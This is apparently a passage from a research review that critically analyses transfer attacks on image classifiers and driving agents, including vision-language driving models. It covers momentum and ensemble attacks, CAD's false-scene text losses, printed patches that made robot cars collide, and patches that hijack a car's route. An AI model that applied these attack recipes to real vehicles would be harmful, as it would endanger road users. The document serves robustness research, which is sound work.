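Making an attack stronger against the surrogate can make it less effective against the target. Dong, Liao and colleagues measured this on image classifiers in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), using Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

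| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

Taking several steps made the attack perfect on the surrogate but less successful on the other two networks. Dong and colleagues explain that the search settles on a perturbation that suits the surrogate's details, much as a network can memorise its training data. Their remedy is momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

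> gₖ₊₁ = μ·gₖ + ∇L(π_s(x + δₖ)) / ‖∇L(π_s(x + δₖ))‖₁
>
> δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + α·sign(gₖ₊₁)

The number μ sets how much earlier gradients count. Dividing each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, stops an unusually large gradient from dominating. A step size α of ε/T keeps the perturbation within the budget for all T steps.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel value is +3, −1, +3 and −1 over four steps. Without momentum, the value alternately rises and falls, ending where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are +3, +2, +5 and +4, so the value rises at every step. Momentum favours changes that help over much of the search, and these are less likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogate at one point.

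Using the same surrogate, Dong and colleagues' momentum attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time against a classifier trained to resist transferred perturbations. But momentum has become a standard part of transfer attacks, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark.

An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once, which helps because averaging their gradients partly cancels the components specific to each surrogate. Suppose, for example, that every model's gradient is the sum of a component shared by all the models and a component specific to that model, and that all these components are equal in length and perpendicular to each other. The cosine of the angle between one surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 0.5. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates leaves the shared component unchanged and halves the length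 of the model-specific part, which raises the cosine to 0.63. Adding more surrogates can't raise the cosine above 0.71, because the target's gradient also has its own specific component.

Dong and colleagues combined classifiers by averaging their logits, the scores a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. This worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. Driving agents often don't have comparable outputs, since one may return a steering value and another a list of waypoints. An attacker would then probably have to combine the losses. Ensembles also require more computation, because each step needs a gradient from every model. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) identifies this as the main limit on their practical use.

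Random input changes provide some of the same variety with less computation. The diverse-input method randomly resizes the image and pads its edges before computing each gradient. A perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions in the surrogate then fails during the search, so the attack has to find a less fragile one. Expectation over transformation does much the same for patches, although it is designed to keep them effective when the viewpoint changes.

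*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* finds that input changes often improve transfer more than gradient refinements do, but that some published comparisons between the two are unfair. Comparisons can mislead partly because some methods average many altered copies of the input per step. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) therefore reports the number of copies separately from the type of change. Zhang, Keung and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred only weakly from CILRS to CILR. They suggest input changes and better gradients as remedies but tested neither.

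A feature-space loss targets the network's internal description of the image instead of its final output. If E is the surrogate's image encoder, the attacker can

> minimise over δ: cos( E(x + δ), E(x) )

so that the encoder describes the altered image as something unlike the original. Models with different tasks can share many of these features, while their last layers differ. The loss also doesn't need a surrogate that drives. However, like the trajectory shift, it has no gradient when δ is zero, so the attacker has to start from random noise or add another loss.

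Other methods target features more selectively. ILA starts with an existing perturbation and strengthens the change it makes at an intermediate layer. FIA targets the features that matter most for recognising the object, to avoid those peculiar to one model.

### Three losses in Cascading Adversarial Disruption

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine several of these ideas in Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), an attack on vision-language models that drive or answer questions about driving. Its surrogate is CLIP, which has an image encoder E_v and a text encoder E_t.

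The first loss uses a false account of the scene. A driving model typically has to recognise what is around it, predict what will happen and plan what to do. CAD starts with an error in the last of these stages and asks GPT-4o to work backwards. If the wrong plan is to drive through a junction, GPT-4o might supply the false prediction that nothing will cross and the false observation that the light is green. CAD joins the texts for all the stages into one passage ŷ and pulls the image towards it:

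> L_text = 1 − cos( E_v(x + δ), E_t(ŷ) )

The attacker aims to cause errors that are consistent with each other. If an attack only hid the red light, the model might still stop because it detected cars crossing.

The second loss concerns the scene as a whole. CLIP compares the clean image with two descriptions, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario". Call the better match d₁ and the other d₂. CAD then tries to reverse the result. Wang and colleagues write this loss with probabilities, but for two descriptions it reduces, up to a constant factor, to

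> L_scene = cos( E_v(x + δ), E_t(d₁) ) − cos( E_v(x + δ), E_t(d₂) )

A dangerous scene should therefore look safe, and vice versa. A safe scene that looks dangerous could make a car brake for no reason.

The third loss, L_diff, is the feature-space loss given above, with E_v as the encoder. CAD minimises the weighted sum

> 0.75·L_text + 0.05·L_scene + 0.75·L_diff

in 160 steps with momentum, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, as in ADvLM.

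When Wang and colleagues removed one loss at a time, the attack weakened by an average of 20% without the false text, 14% without the scene loss and 15% without the feature loss. They nevertheless conclude that the scene loss contributes more than the feature loss, based on how the score changed when they adjusted the weights.

They made these adjustments by testing on Dolphins, which is also one of the targets. An attacker with no access to the target couldn't do this, so the main results on Dolphins may be somewhat too favourable, though the attack also worked on other models.

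Wang and colleagues also chose the surrogate by testing on Dolphins. Without an attack, Dolphins scored 44.9 on its question-answering benchmark. Under attack, it scored 34.7 with either CLIP or BLIP as the surrogate, 35.1 with CoCa, 39.9 with ALBEF and 41.5 with VLMo. They say that CLIP outperformed the rest, but its lead over BLIP was 0.07 points, while CAD's score on Dolphins varied by about 1 point between runs. The choice of encoder clearly matters, but the differences among CLIP, BLIP and CoCa are too small to rank them.

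PGD noise transferred between driving models was less effective than CAD. Noise computed on DriveLM lowered Dolphins' score only to 41.5. Noise computed on Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score from 53.6 to 49.2, while CAD lowered it to 46.3. CAD caused its largest drop on GPT-4o, from 47.6 to 33.9, but that result is less independent than the others because GPT-4o also wrote the false texts and graded some of the answers.

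### CAD in the simulator and on robot cars

Wang and colleagues tested CAD in CARLA on the instruction-following agent LMDrive. They attacked the camera images once every 50 frames and ran each test three times. The infraction score in the table is the penalty multiplier.

| Attack | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.29 ± 0.53 | 59.32 ± 6.69 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |
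| PGD | 47.53 ± 0.99 | 56.06 ± 1.61 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| ZOO-Adam | 44.09 ± 4.79 | 51.79 ± 8.11 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| SGA | 42.92 ± 2.16 | 54.89 ± 2.38 | 0.82 ± 0.01 |
| CAD | 39.99 ± 0.85 | 54.59 ± 2.10 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |

CAD lowered LMDrive's driving score from 49.29 to 39.99, more than any of the other attacks. SGA, an earlier attack on vision-language models, came closest. Even without an attack, LMDrive finished only about 59% of its routes, so the attacks had less good driving to disrupt than they would with a stronger agent.

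Route completion fell to 51.79% under ZOO-Adam, a version of the query-based attack ZOO, and to 54.59% under CAD. The 2.8-point difference is small compared with ZOO-Adam's spread of 8.11, so three runs are too few to show which attack shortens routes more. The driving score separates the two attacks better because CAD caused more infractions. Unlike CAD, ZOO-Adam also had to query the target directly.

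Wang and colleagues found that a simple defence, passing the images through a network trained to remove adversarial noise, raised LMDrive's driving score under CAD from 39.99 to 47.47, recovering much of the loss. On DriveLM, the same network recovered only 0.4 of the 7.2 points lost.

The physical test used two kinds of small robot car, JetBot and LIMO, on an indoor track. Dolphins generated a command such as "Keep going straight" from the camera image, and the language model LLaMA converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. Adversarial patches were computed with CAD's three losses and no limit on colour changes, then printed and placed on a stop sign and on a second LIMO that served as an obstacle.

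Each car drove three routes three times with the patches and three times without. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 when there were. LIMO failed all nine of its runs with patches and once drove straight into the obstacle.

A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. It's less certain that the computed pattern caused it, because Wang and colleagues compared the patched objects only with bare ones, not with objects carrying a random pattern of the same size. Any bright square on a stop sign might confuse a model that already failed more than a quarter of its runs.

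### Attacking a video over time

CAD treats a driving video as a set of images. Bin Jahlan and colleagues developed the Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack (STCA), which also targets the relationship between frames. They used it against three models that describe driving videos in words: Video-LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Dolphins.

STCA first uses Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA to generate several captions of the video. It then uses CLIP to pick the three captions that fit the video best and compare their average embedding with each frame. The attack selects the 60 frames that match most closely. This selection probably had no effect on nuScenes, one of the two datasets, because each clip had only about 40 frames.

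The spatial stage then uses an object detector to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in the selected frames, and changes only the pixels inside the boxes. It uses TCL, a vision-language model, as the surrogate and pushes each frame's embedding away from the captions. The attack uses momentum and repeats the calculation at five image sizes, from half to one and a half times the original.

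The temporal stage uses a second surrogate, LanguageBind, which extends one of CLIP's encoders to video. By comparing the object boxes in consecutive frames, the attack finds the areas where something has moved. It perturbs those areas to make the embeddings of neighbouring frames less alike, which means lowering

> L_time = (1/(K − 1)) Σₜ mₜ · cos( E(x′ₜ), E(xₜ₊₁) )

where K is the number of frames, x′ₜ is an attacked frame, xₜ₊₁ is the next frame and mₜ gives weight to motion. A second loss keeps the video's embedding away from the captions.

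| Target | BDD100K, spatial stage only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, spatial stage only | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

Adding the temporal stage raised the success rate by 25 to 39 percentage points on the two general-purpose models. On Dolphins, the only one of the three built for driving, it helped on nuScenes but not on the 800 videos from BDD100K. Part of the gain may come from the extra noise. The frames' similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on BDD100K and from 0.98 to 0.79 on nuScenes.

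These percentages are weak evidence of how the attack would affect driving, since no car drives in any of the tests. The attack counts as successful if the model's descriptions before and after it have a word overlap below 0.5, where the overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two descriptions. A harmless rewording from "The car slows for the pedestrian" to "the vehicle brakes because someone is crossing" would count as a success, because the sentences share only one word out of eleven. If the attack changed "The light ahead is red" to "the light ahead is green", it would count as a failure despite the dangerous mistake, because four of the six words are shared. Bin Jahlan and colleagues also don't report how often the descriptions would change under random noise.

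They suggest that training on driving scenes makes Dolphins more robust. But when Wang and colleagues tested CAD, Dolphins lost a larger share of its score than any other model except GPT-4o. The scoring may explain some of the disagreement, because a model that describes every clip in similar driving vocabulary will keep a high word overlap even when it gets the scene wrong.

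## How much strength is lost when surrogate and target differ

Some transferred attacks keep most of their strength on the target, and others lose nearly all of it. The simplest explanation is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's.

### The cosine between two gradients

Write g_s for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image x, and g_t for the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. A small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about

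> L_t(x + δ) − L_t(x) ≈ g_t · δ

Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, a white-box attacker does best with a step of length ε along g_t, which raises the loss by ε‖g_t‖. An attacker who has only the surrogate steps along g_s instead, so δ = ε·g_s/‖g_s‖. The target's loss then rises by

> ε · (g_t · g_s) / ‖g_s‖ = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

A transferred step has the white-box effect multiplied by the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients. At a cosine of 0.1, the step has a tenth of the white-box effect, and at a negative cosine it makes the target drive better by the attacker's measure.

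In the linear example from the white-box section, a cosine of 0.1 between the two models' gradients reduces the steering shift from 0.24 to 0.024. If all the weights are equally large, the gradients agree in sign on 55% of the pixel values, barely more than chance. The shift is still about 40 times what random noise produces, because the small agreement adds up over 150,528 values.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both factors in the formula, the alignment of the two gradients and the size of the target's gradient, as conditions for transfer. It connects the gradient's size to the target's complexity. A large target gradient helps attacks from any surrogate and white-box attacks equally, so dividing the transferred effect by the white-box effect on the same target cancels the gradient's size and leaves the cosine between the two gradients.

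The formula doesn't include the size of the surrogate's gradient, which fits a result on image classifiers in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The study ranked 68 defended classifiers by how well they resisted white-box attacks and took a representative surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. For each of its nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the transfer of its attacks was between −0.5 and 0.5. With about ten surrogates, these correlations make a strong link unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

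The formula describes small steps and smooth loss functions, but most studies report success rates, which depend on a threshold and can therefore hide a substantial drop in strength or make a moderate one look like total failure. Suppose a white-box attack moves the steering by 0.5 on every frame, and success requires a change of more than 0.3. With a cosine of 0.7, the transferred attack moves the steering by 0.35 and still succeeds every time, but with a cosine of 0.5, it moves the steering by only 0.25 and never succeeds.

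### Why driving policies have different gradients

Policy mismatch, the difference between how surrogate and target respond to the same situation, can be present even when the cosine between their gradients is high. If the target always steers 0.1 further right than the surrogate, their gradients are identical and every perturbation keeps its full effect. Conversely, two agents can give the same output on every ordinary frame but have a low cosine because one relies on the kerb and the other on the lane markings. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of transfer attacks to misaligned driving policies, but misaligned policies can still be sensitive to the same pixels.

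The two agents in their tests, TransFuser and SimLingo, differ in several ways that could lower the cosine:

- **Sensors.** TransFuser also has LiDAR, so it may rely on the image for different things than an agent that only has a camera.
- **Encoder.** TransFuser processes the image with a RegNet, a convolutional network, while SimLingo's encoder, InternViT, is a Transformer.
- **Training data.** TransFuser learned from 228,000 frames recorded at 2 per second, or about 32 hours of driving. SimLingo learned from 3.1 million frames at 4 per second, or about 215 hours, with a different automated expert at the wheel.

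The surrogate and target can also produce different types of output, although both of these agents plan waypoints. The perturbation that most changes a steering value may not be the one that most changes a written recommendation.

Differences in image preparation can affect how well an attack transfers, even when the cameras are identical. In *Off the Rails*, where universal perturbations had almost no effect across planner families, the attacker adds the noise to the raw camera frame, and each planner then crops, stitches and resizes the frame in its own way. If a planner halves the resolution by averaging blocks of four pixels, noise with random signs within each block shrinks to half its typical size. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the effect of a target that smooths or ignores the pixels the surrogate relied on to an additional layer of defence.

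An older experiment by Deng and colleagues nearly isolates the effect of architecture, because they trained their three steering networks on the same Udacity recordings, with the same image size and a single steering output. With a success threshold of 0.3, the optimised universal perturbations succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on the networks they were made for, but only 0.5% to 30% of the time on the other two.

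The 30% rate came from a perturbation made on VGG16 and used on the NVIDIA network, while the rate in the opposite direction was only 2.6%. Alignment alone can't explain this gap, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. The NVIDIA network may have larger gradients, which would also explain why the weak iterated FGSM attack, with white-box access, succeeded on 32% of its frames but only 16% of VGG16's. Deng and colleagues suggest that regression models fit their data in more varied ways than classifiers do, but they leave that hypothesis to future work.

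### When the two cars reach different places

The formula compares the two gradients at the same image, but in a closed-loop drive the surrogate and target soon receive different images. Suppose an attacker prepares a sequence of perturbations by driving the surrogate down a road at 36 km/h, and the target drives the same road at 30 km/h. After three seconds, the target is 5 metres behind the position that the current perturbation was made for. The target may also have taken a different lane or stopped for a light that the surrogate passed.

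A successful perturbation can widen the gap between surrogate and target. The two agents respond to it slightly differently, so they then see different views, and their responses diverge further. The attack then depends on how the target behaves in situations the surrogate never reached.

An attacker who can read the target's camera feed can avoid a mismatch in views by running the surrogate on the target's own frames, if there is time. A patch or universal perturbation has to work on whatever views the target reaches, so one optimised on the surrogate's drives may be fitted to the wrong views. Tests on recorded frames don't measure the resulting loss of attack strength.

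### TransFuser and SimLingo in both directions

Zeng and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of two differently built agents. They used one agent to make altered images and tested them on the other, in both directions. The table gives the attacks' success rates on recorded frames. The ranges for direct attacks cover complex and common traffic for TransFuser, and day and night scenes for SimLingo.

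| Attack | On TransFuser, made on TransFuser | On TransFuser, made on SimLingo | On SimLingo, made on SimLingo | On SimLingo, made on TransFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80–90% | 8.4% | 77–79% | 47.2% |
| PGD | 85–92% | 8.4% | 95–97% | 50.7% |
| DiffAttack | 60–61% | 12.6% | 59–60% | 48.4% |
| PerC-AL | 97–99% | 3.4% | 71–73% | 45.8% |
| NCF | 7–15% | 8.6% | 25–32% | 45.0% |
| AFM | 69–88% | 12.8% | 86–87% | 46.7% |

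DiffAttack and Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), Zeng and colleagues' method, alter the image through a generative model. PerC-AL and NCF change the image's colours. AFM is a gray-box attack, so its direct results aren't fully white-box.

PGD's success rate on TransFuser fell from 85–92% to 8.4% when the adversarial images were generated against SimLingo instead of TransFuser itself. The average trajectory shift fell from almost 6 metres to 0.32 metres, about 5% of the direct effect. TransFuser's LiDAR input doesn't explain this drop, because the direct attack also left the LiDAR data unchanged and still succeeded most of the time.

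The drop is less informative for some of the other attacks, because the transferred images were much less distorted. Zeng and colleagues measure similarity to the original image with SSIM, where 1 means identical. PerC-AL's images scored 0.20 when made on TransFuser and 0.96 when made on SimLingo, so its 97–99% result came from badly damaged images and its 3.4% result from nearly intact ones. PGD's two scores were similar (0.72–0.73 and 0.76), so its result is better evidence of how much strength is lost when the model changes.

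AFM had the highest success rate in this direction, 12.8%, but DiffAttack was only 0.2 percentage points lower. The test may also have been small, since the rates of 3.36%, 8.40% and 12.61% match 4, 10 and 15 successes in 119 frames.

In the opposite direction, from TransFuser to SimLingo, PGD's success rate fell from 95–97% to 50.7%. This may not show much better transfer, because all six attacks scored between 45% and 51%, although their direct success rates on SimLingo ranged from 25% to 97%. NCF scored higher when made on TransFuser (45%) than when made on SimLingo itself (25–32%), and computing an attack on a model other than the target shouldn't improve it.

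One possible explanation is that SimLingo fails on about 45% of these frames whenever the image is disturbed, or even when it isn't. Testing this would require random noise of the same size and a set of clean images, but Zeng and colleagues' transfer results include neither control. If random noise alone produced a 45% success rate, PGD noise made on TransFuser would add about 6 points, compared with 50 to 52 points for PGD noise made on SimLingo. The transferred attack would then have about 11% of the direct attack's effect, close to the 9–10% for transfer from SimLingo to TransFuser.

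Larger distortions may also have contributed, since they could offset some of the loss from a poorly matched surrogate. DiffAttack, PerC-AL and AFM all changed the image more with TransFuser as the surrogate than with SimLingo. In daytime scenes, for example, the similarity of AFM's images to the originals was 0.87 when they were made on TransFuser and 0.96 when they were made on SimLingo.

The transfer results don't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that any agent with a Transformer backbone remains highly susceptible to AFM. On TransFuser, the attack failed 87% of the time, and on SimLingo it did slightly worse than FGSM. Both agents contain Transformers, so comparing them also can't show whether attacks transfer because of the Transformer.

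### Patches across three vision-language agents

Fernandez and colleagues found much less loss when they tested the roadside patch made for each of their three vision-language models on the other two. They counted an attack as successful on a frame if the model recommended the unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. They concluded that patches keep 73% to 91% of their success rate on other models.

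They define the transfer rate as the success on the target divided by the same patch's success on its source. The formula for transfer suggests a different denominator. Dividing by the effect on the source gives

> (‖g_t‖ / ‖g_s‖) · cos(g_s, g_t)

Dividing a patch's success rate on the target by its success rate on the surrogate mixes the alignment of the two models with how easy each is to attack. A patch made on a resistant surrogate looks highly transferable because its success rate there was low. Dividing instead by the target's self-attack rate, the success rate of a patch designed for that target, comes closer to measuring what the attacker loses by not having access to the target.

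The table shows both ratios for the crosswalk scenario. The self-attack rates were 76.0% for Dolphins, 84.4% for OmniDrive and 71.7% for LeapVAD.

| Patch made on | Tested on | Success | Ratio as reported | Ratio to the target's self-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | OmniDrive | 58.3% | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Dolphins | LeapVAD | 62.1% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| OmniDrive | Dolphins | 61.7% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
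| OmniDrive | LeapVAD | 68.5% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| LeapVAD | Dolphins | 65.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| LeapVAD | OmniDrive | 72.1% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The patch transferred from Dolphins to OmniDrive kept 58.3/84.4 = 0.69 of what a patch made for OmniDrive achieved, not 0.77. The last row contains an error in the original. By Fernandez and colleagues' definition, the ratio should be 72.1/71.7 = 1.01, but they divided by OmniDrive's rate in this one case. They made the same error in the highway scenario. A ratio above 1 would have suggested that the patch became stronger when moved to a model it wasn't made for.

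With the targets' own rates as the denominator, the average ratio is still high, at 0.84, but the ranking of the models changes. Fernandez and colleagues report that LeapVAD produces the most transferable patches and OmniDrive the least transferable. By the new measure, OmniDrive's patches transfer best, at 0.88 on average, followed by LeapVAD's at 0.86 and Dolphins' at 0.78.

The new ratios also weaken their explanation for the transfer pattern. They argue that patches transfer easily between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use image encoders based on CLIP, while OmniDrive's EVA-CLIP encoder isolates it somewhat. But the best-matched pair is now OmniDrive and LeapVAD. EVA-CLIP is also a variant of CLIP, so the study has no model from outside the CLIP family for comparison.

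Small differences between these ratios mean little. Each success rate comes from five runs of 8 to 12 sampled frames. With 50 independent frames, a rate of 65% would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the real error is probably larger because neighbouring frames in a run aren't independent. The vulnerability scores are also close, at 0.820 for Dolphins and 0.810 and 0.814 for the other two, though Fernandez and colleagues call Dolphins the most vulnerable to transferred patches.

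How often the models recommended the unsafe action without any patch matters more. Fernandez and colleagues measured this but don't report it. If OmniDrive recommended the unsafe action on 40% of clean frames, the Dolphins patch would have added 18 percentage points and OmniDrive's own patch 44, and the ratio between the two patches would fall from 0.69 to 0.41. They also didn't test a patch of random colours. Each search started from random colours and tried few directions for a patch of that size, so any garish panel beside the road might produce part of the effect.

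The results for a universal patch optimised on all three models together make this more plausible. It should have had an advantage over patches made on one model, and it succeeded on 64% of frames with Dolphins, 70% with OmniDrive and 64% with LeapVAD. But for every target, at least one patch made on a single model other than the target did slightly better. Either the joint search worked badly or the optimisation mattered less than it seems.

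The ratios also don't show how much of a white-box attack's strength survives transfer, because the self-attacks used estimated gradients. A white-box patch might succeed more often on its own model, which would lower every ratio.

### Hijacking patches on close relatives

Transfer was also strong in *Beyond Crash*, but it was between versions of the same agent. The attacker tries to lead the target car to a place the attacker chooses, without causing a crash. The attacker's car drives about 12 metres ahead of the target and shows patches on a rear-mounted screen. Each patch is meant to make the target steer at one of five angles, from 18° left to 18° right.

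To make the patches robust, the attacker optimises each one against simulated changes in its surroundings:

> minimise over δ: max over δ_b, δ_s of L(y\*, y)

Here δ is the patch, y\* is the output the attacker wants and y is the agent's actual output. The inner step searches for changes to the background, δ_b, and to other inputs such as GPS, δ_s, that make the patch fail. The outer step then improves the patch with those changes applied.

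During the drive, a rear-facing camera tracks the target. If the target drifts from the attacker's route, the system switches to a patch that should steer it back. The system brought both SimLingo and TCP to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, using patches optimised beforehand with model weights. In separate weather tests, heavy rain and reflections on the screen caused some failures. On a small physical car running TCP, with a phone as the screen, the left patch produced an average steering angle of 20.5° to the left, and the right patch 13.1° to the right.

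*Beyond Crash* tested transfer with patches from one public version of TCP. A second version followed 100% of each of the attacker's four routes. A further-trained copy of that second version followed 100% of two routes, 89% of the third and 79% of the fourth, although the paper summarises the result as 100%.

These figures may understate the loss of strength, because the attacker corrects for it. If a patch meant to steer the car by 6° steers it by only 3°, the attacker's system can detect the drift and switch to the 18° patch. The share of the route completed also includes the stretch before the first junction, where the attacker's route and the original route are the same.

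The study's other measure, which comes closer to the effect of a single patch, is how often the steering changed in the intended direction after the attacker switched patches. The rate was 73–100% on the second version and 71–76% on the further-trained copy, compared with an average of about 78% for patches made with TCP's weights. Random changes would score about 50%, and the measure doesn't include how far the car steered. The patches clearly still influenced the related agents, but four routes are too few to tell whether they kept their full strength.

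Closely related models don't always share weaknesses, as the weak transfer from CILRS to CILR showed. Zhang, Keung and colleagues used faint perturbations fixed in advance, so the attacker couldn't correct for a weaker response during the drive.

### Dangerous manoeuvres instead of altered pixels

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of transfer that doesn't depend on gradients. It changed how another car in the scene drives, for example by making it cut in front of the target. A generative model proposes paths for that car, a simulator makes them physically possible, and a scoring rule favours paths that come close to the target without hitting it. After five rounds of refinement, a second generative model renders the scene as video from six cameras.

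The resulting 156 scenes raised UniAD's average collision rate from 0.29% to 3.95% of samples and VAD's from 0.26% to 7.05%. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive also collided more often. All these tests were open-loop.

Xu and colleagues tested transfer by using each model in turn as the surrogate. They kept the scenes in which the surrogate's plan led to at least one collision and counted how often the other three models failed in them. They report that a substantial portion of the scenes transferred.

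This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one collision anywhere in a scene counts as failure. With about 39 samples per scene, a model that collided in 4% of samples, independently of each other, would fail in about 80% of scenes even if no surrogate had selected them. Real collisions cluster in the hardest scenes, so the failure rate without selection is probably lower. Comparing the failure rate in the selected scenes with the rate in all scenes would show whether one model's failure predicts another's.

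If the attack transfers, shared gradients are an unlikely reason, because the scoring rule does not use the driving models. A car that suddenly cuts in is hard for any driver, and all four models learned from similar ordinary traffic. Success on such scenes is therefore weak evidence of whether pixel noise would transfer between the same models.

### Encoders, visibility and the type of answer

A shared encoder could explain why patches transferred between TCP versions but PGD noise mostly failed to transfer between SimLingo and TransFuser. If both agents first process an image in the same way, an error at that stage reaches both. The partial transfer within one planner family in *Off the Rails* also fits this explanation. But related agents share more than an encoder, and none of these studies changed only the encoder. Fernandez and colleagues' results offer little support for the explanation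 when the ratios use the targets' own rates.

Visible patches might also transfer better than faint noise. In the formula, a larger budget can make up for a low cosine, and a patch's broad areas of colour survive resizing better than pixel-level noise. But visibility isn't enough, since Zeng and colleagues' PGD images were clearly distorted and only 8.4% of those made on SimLingo succeeded on TransFuser. None of these studies tested patches and noise on the same pair of agents, which would separate the effect of the attack from that of the models.

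The evidence that the type of answer matters is somewhat better. Fernandez and colleagues counted recommended actions, of which there are only a few, while Zeng and colleagues required the planned path to become unsafe. Changing "brake" to "accelerate" in a text answer may take a smaller internal change than moving a planned path by metres. Teymoorianfard and colleagues' attack on Alpamayo supports this, since it changed the written reasoning far more often than the path. However, their attack altered text inputs and queried the target directly, so it doesn't show that text answers make image attacks transfer better.

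The missing controls may explain part of the disagreement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids one of these problems by testing only on 500 samples that every surrogate and target classified correctly before the attack. Even then, choosing a suitable surrogate was enough to produce high success rates on image classifiers under the usual test. According to the study, that test can overestimate genuine transfer.

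## Attacks with partial knowledge or a few queries

Without the target's weights, an attacker can compute the attack on a surrogate model, which makes it weaker, or query the target, which takes time. Two approaches reduce both drawbacks. An attacker who knows part of the target, such as its image encoder, can compute exact gradients for that part. Attackers can also use a surrogate to choose their queries, so that they need far fewer.

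### What "gray-box" covers

Researchers usually call attacks with partial knowledge gray-box, but they define the term differently. The NIST taxonomy uses it for a range of attackers, including those who know the model's feature representation, the numbers into which it converts an input. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, gives narrower examples, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or one who has similar training data but not the weights.

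Two surveys of physical attacks use "gray-box" for attackers whom most papers would call black-box. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a gray-box attacker can query the model but not read its parameters. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "gray-box" as another name for transfer attacks. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for an attacker who knows which image encoder the model contains and computes the attack on a copy of that encoder.

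### Adversarial Flow Matching, step by step

Zeng and colleagues consider gray-box attacks on driving agents underexplored, and developed Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM) to fill the gap. They divide the agent into a Transformer backbone Φ, which turns the image x into features, and a remainder φ, which turns the features and a navigation command c into a planned path:

> y = φ(Φ(x), c)

The attacker has gradients through Φ but not through φ, so it can't directly maximise the error in the path. AFM instead pushes the features away from their clean values and relies on φ to turn the changed features into a wrong path.

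The attack alters the image through two generative networks, which stay fixed. An autoencoder compresses an image into a latent code, a shorter list of numbers, and expands the code back into an image. A flow-matching network turns random noise into latent codes. Ordinary flow matching follows a changing velocity through many small steps, but this network predicts the average velocity u over the whole path from noise to code, so it needs only one step.

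For each frame, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image into a latent code z.
2. The flow network runs backwards for one step, which gives a noise-level code z_mid.
3. The attacker adds a perturbation: z_start = z_mid + δ_z.
4. The flow network predicts the average velocity at z_start, and the attacker adds a second perturbation, δ_u.
5. One step forward gives the altered code: z_adv = z_start − (u(z_start) + δ_u).
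6. The decoder turns z_adv into an image x′, and the backbone computes its features.
7. The attacker updates δ_z and δ_u to lower the loss, clips each of their values to between −0.03 and 0.03, and returns to step 3.

The loss is

> −3.0·L_feat − 4.5·L_attn + 6.0·|σ(z_adv) − σ(z)|

L_feat is the squared distance between the attacked and clean features, with triple weight on the lower 45% of the feature map, where the road usually is. L_attn is a similar distance, weighted by the backbone's attention to each part of the image. The last term keeps the spread σ of the altered code close to the original's, so that the image stays realistic.

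Step 5 subtracts δ_u directly from the final code, so perturbing the "velocity field" amounts to adding noise after the flow network, while δ_z adds noise before it. The attention weights may have little effect, because the attack divides the attention values by 4.5 before applying a softmax, which flattens the differences between them. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the most important part of the image gets at most 25% more weight than the least important.

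A feature distance normally has no gradient at the clean image. AFM can still start with both perturbations at zero because the autoencoder and the flow network don't reproduce the image exactly, so the features already differ slightly. This reconstruction error alone may also disturb the agent. The comparisons of attacks don't include images rebuilt with no perturbation, which would have been a useful control.

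### Fifty iterations for one frame

AFM generates an image in one step (step 5), but the attacker repeats the loop containing that step 50 times for each frame. Each iteration runs forwards and backwards through the flow network, the decoder and the backbone. An iteration takes about 0.13 seconds, so a frame takes about 6.7 seconds. Zeng and colleagues write that one-step generation lets AFM bypass the delay of iterative optimisation, but it only shortens that delay. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model that needs many steps per image, takes 10 to 11 seconds, so AFM saves about a third of the time.

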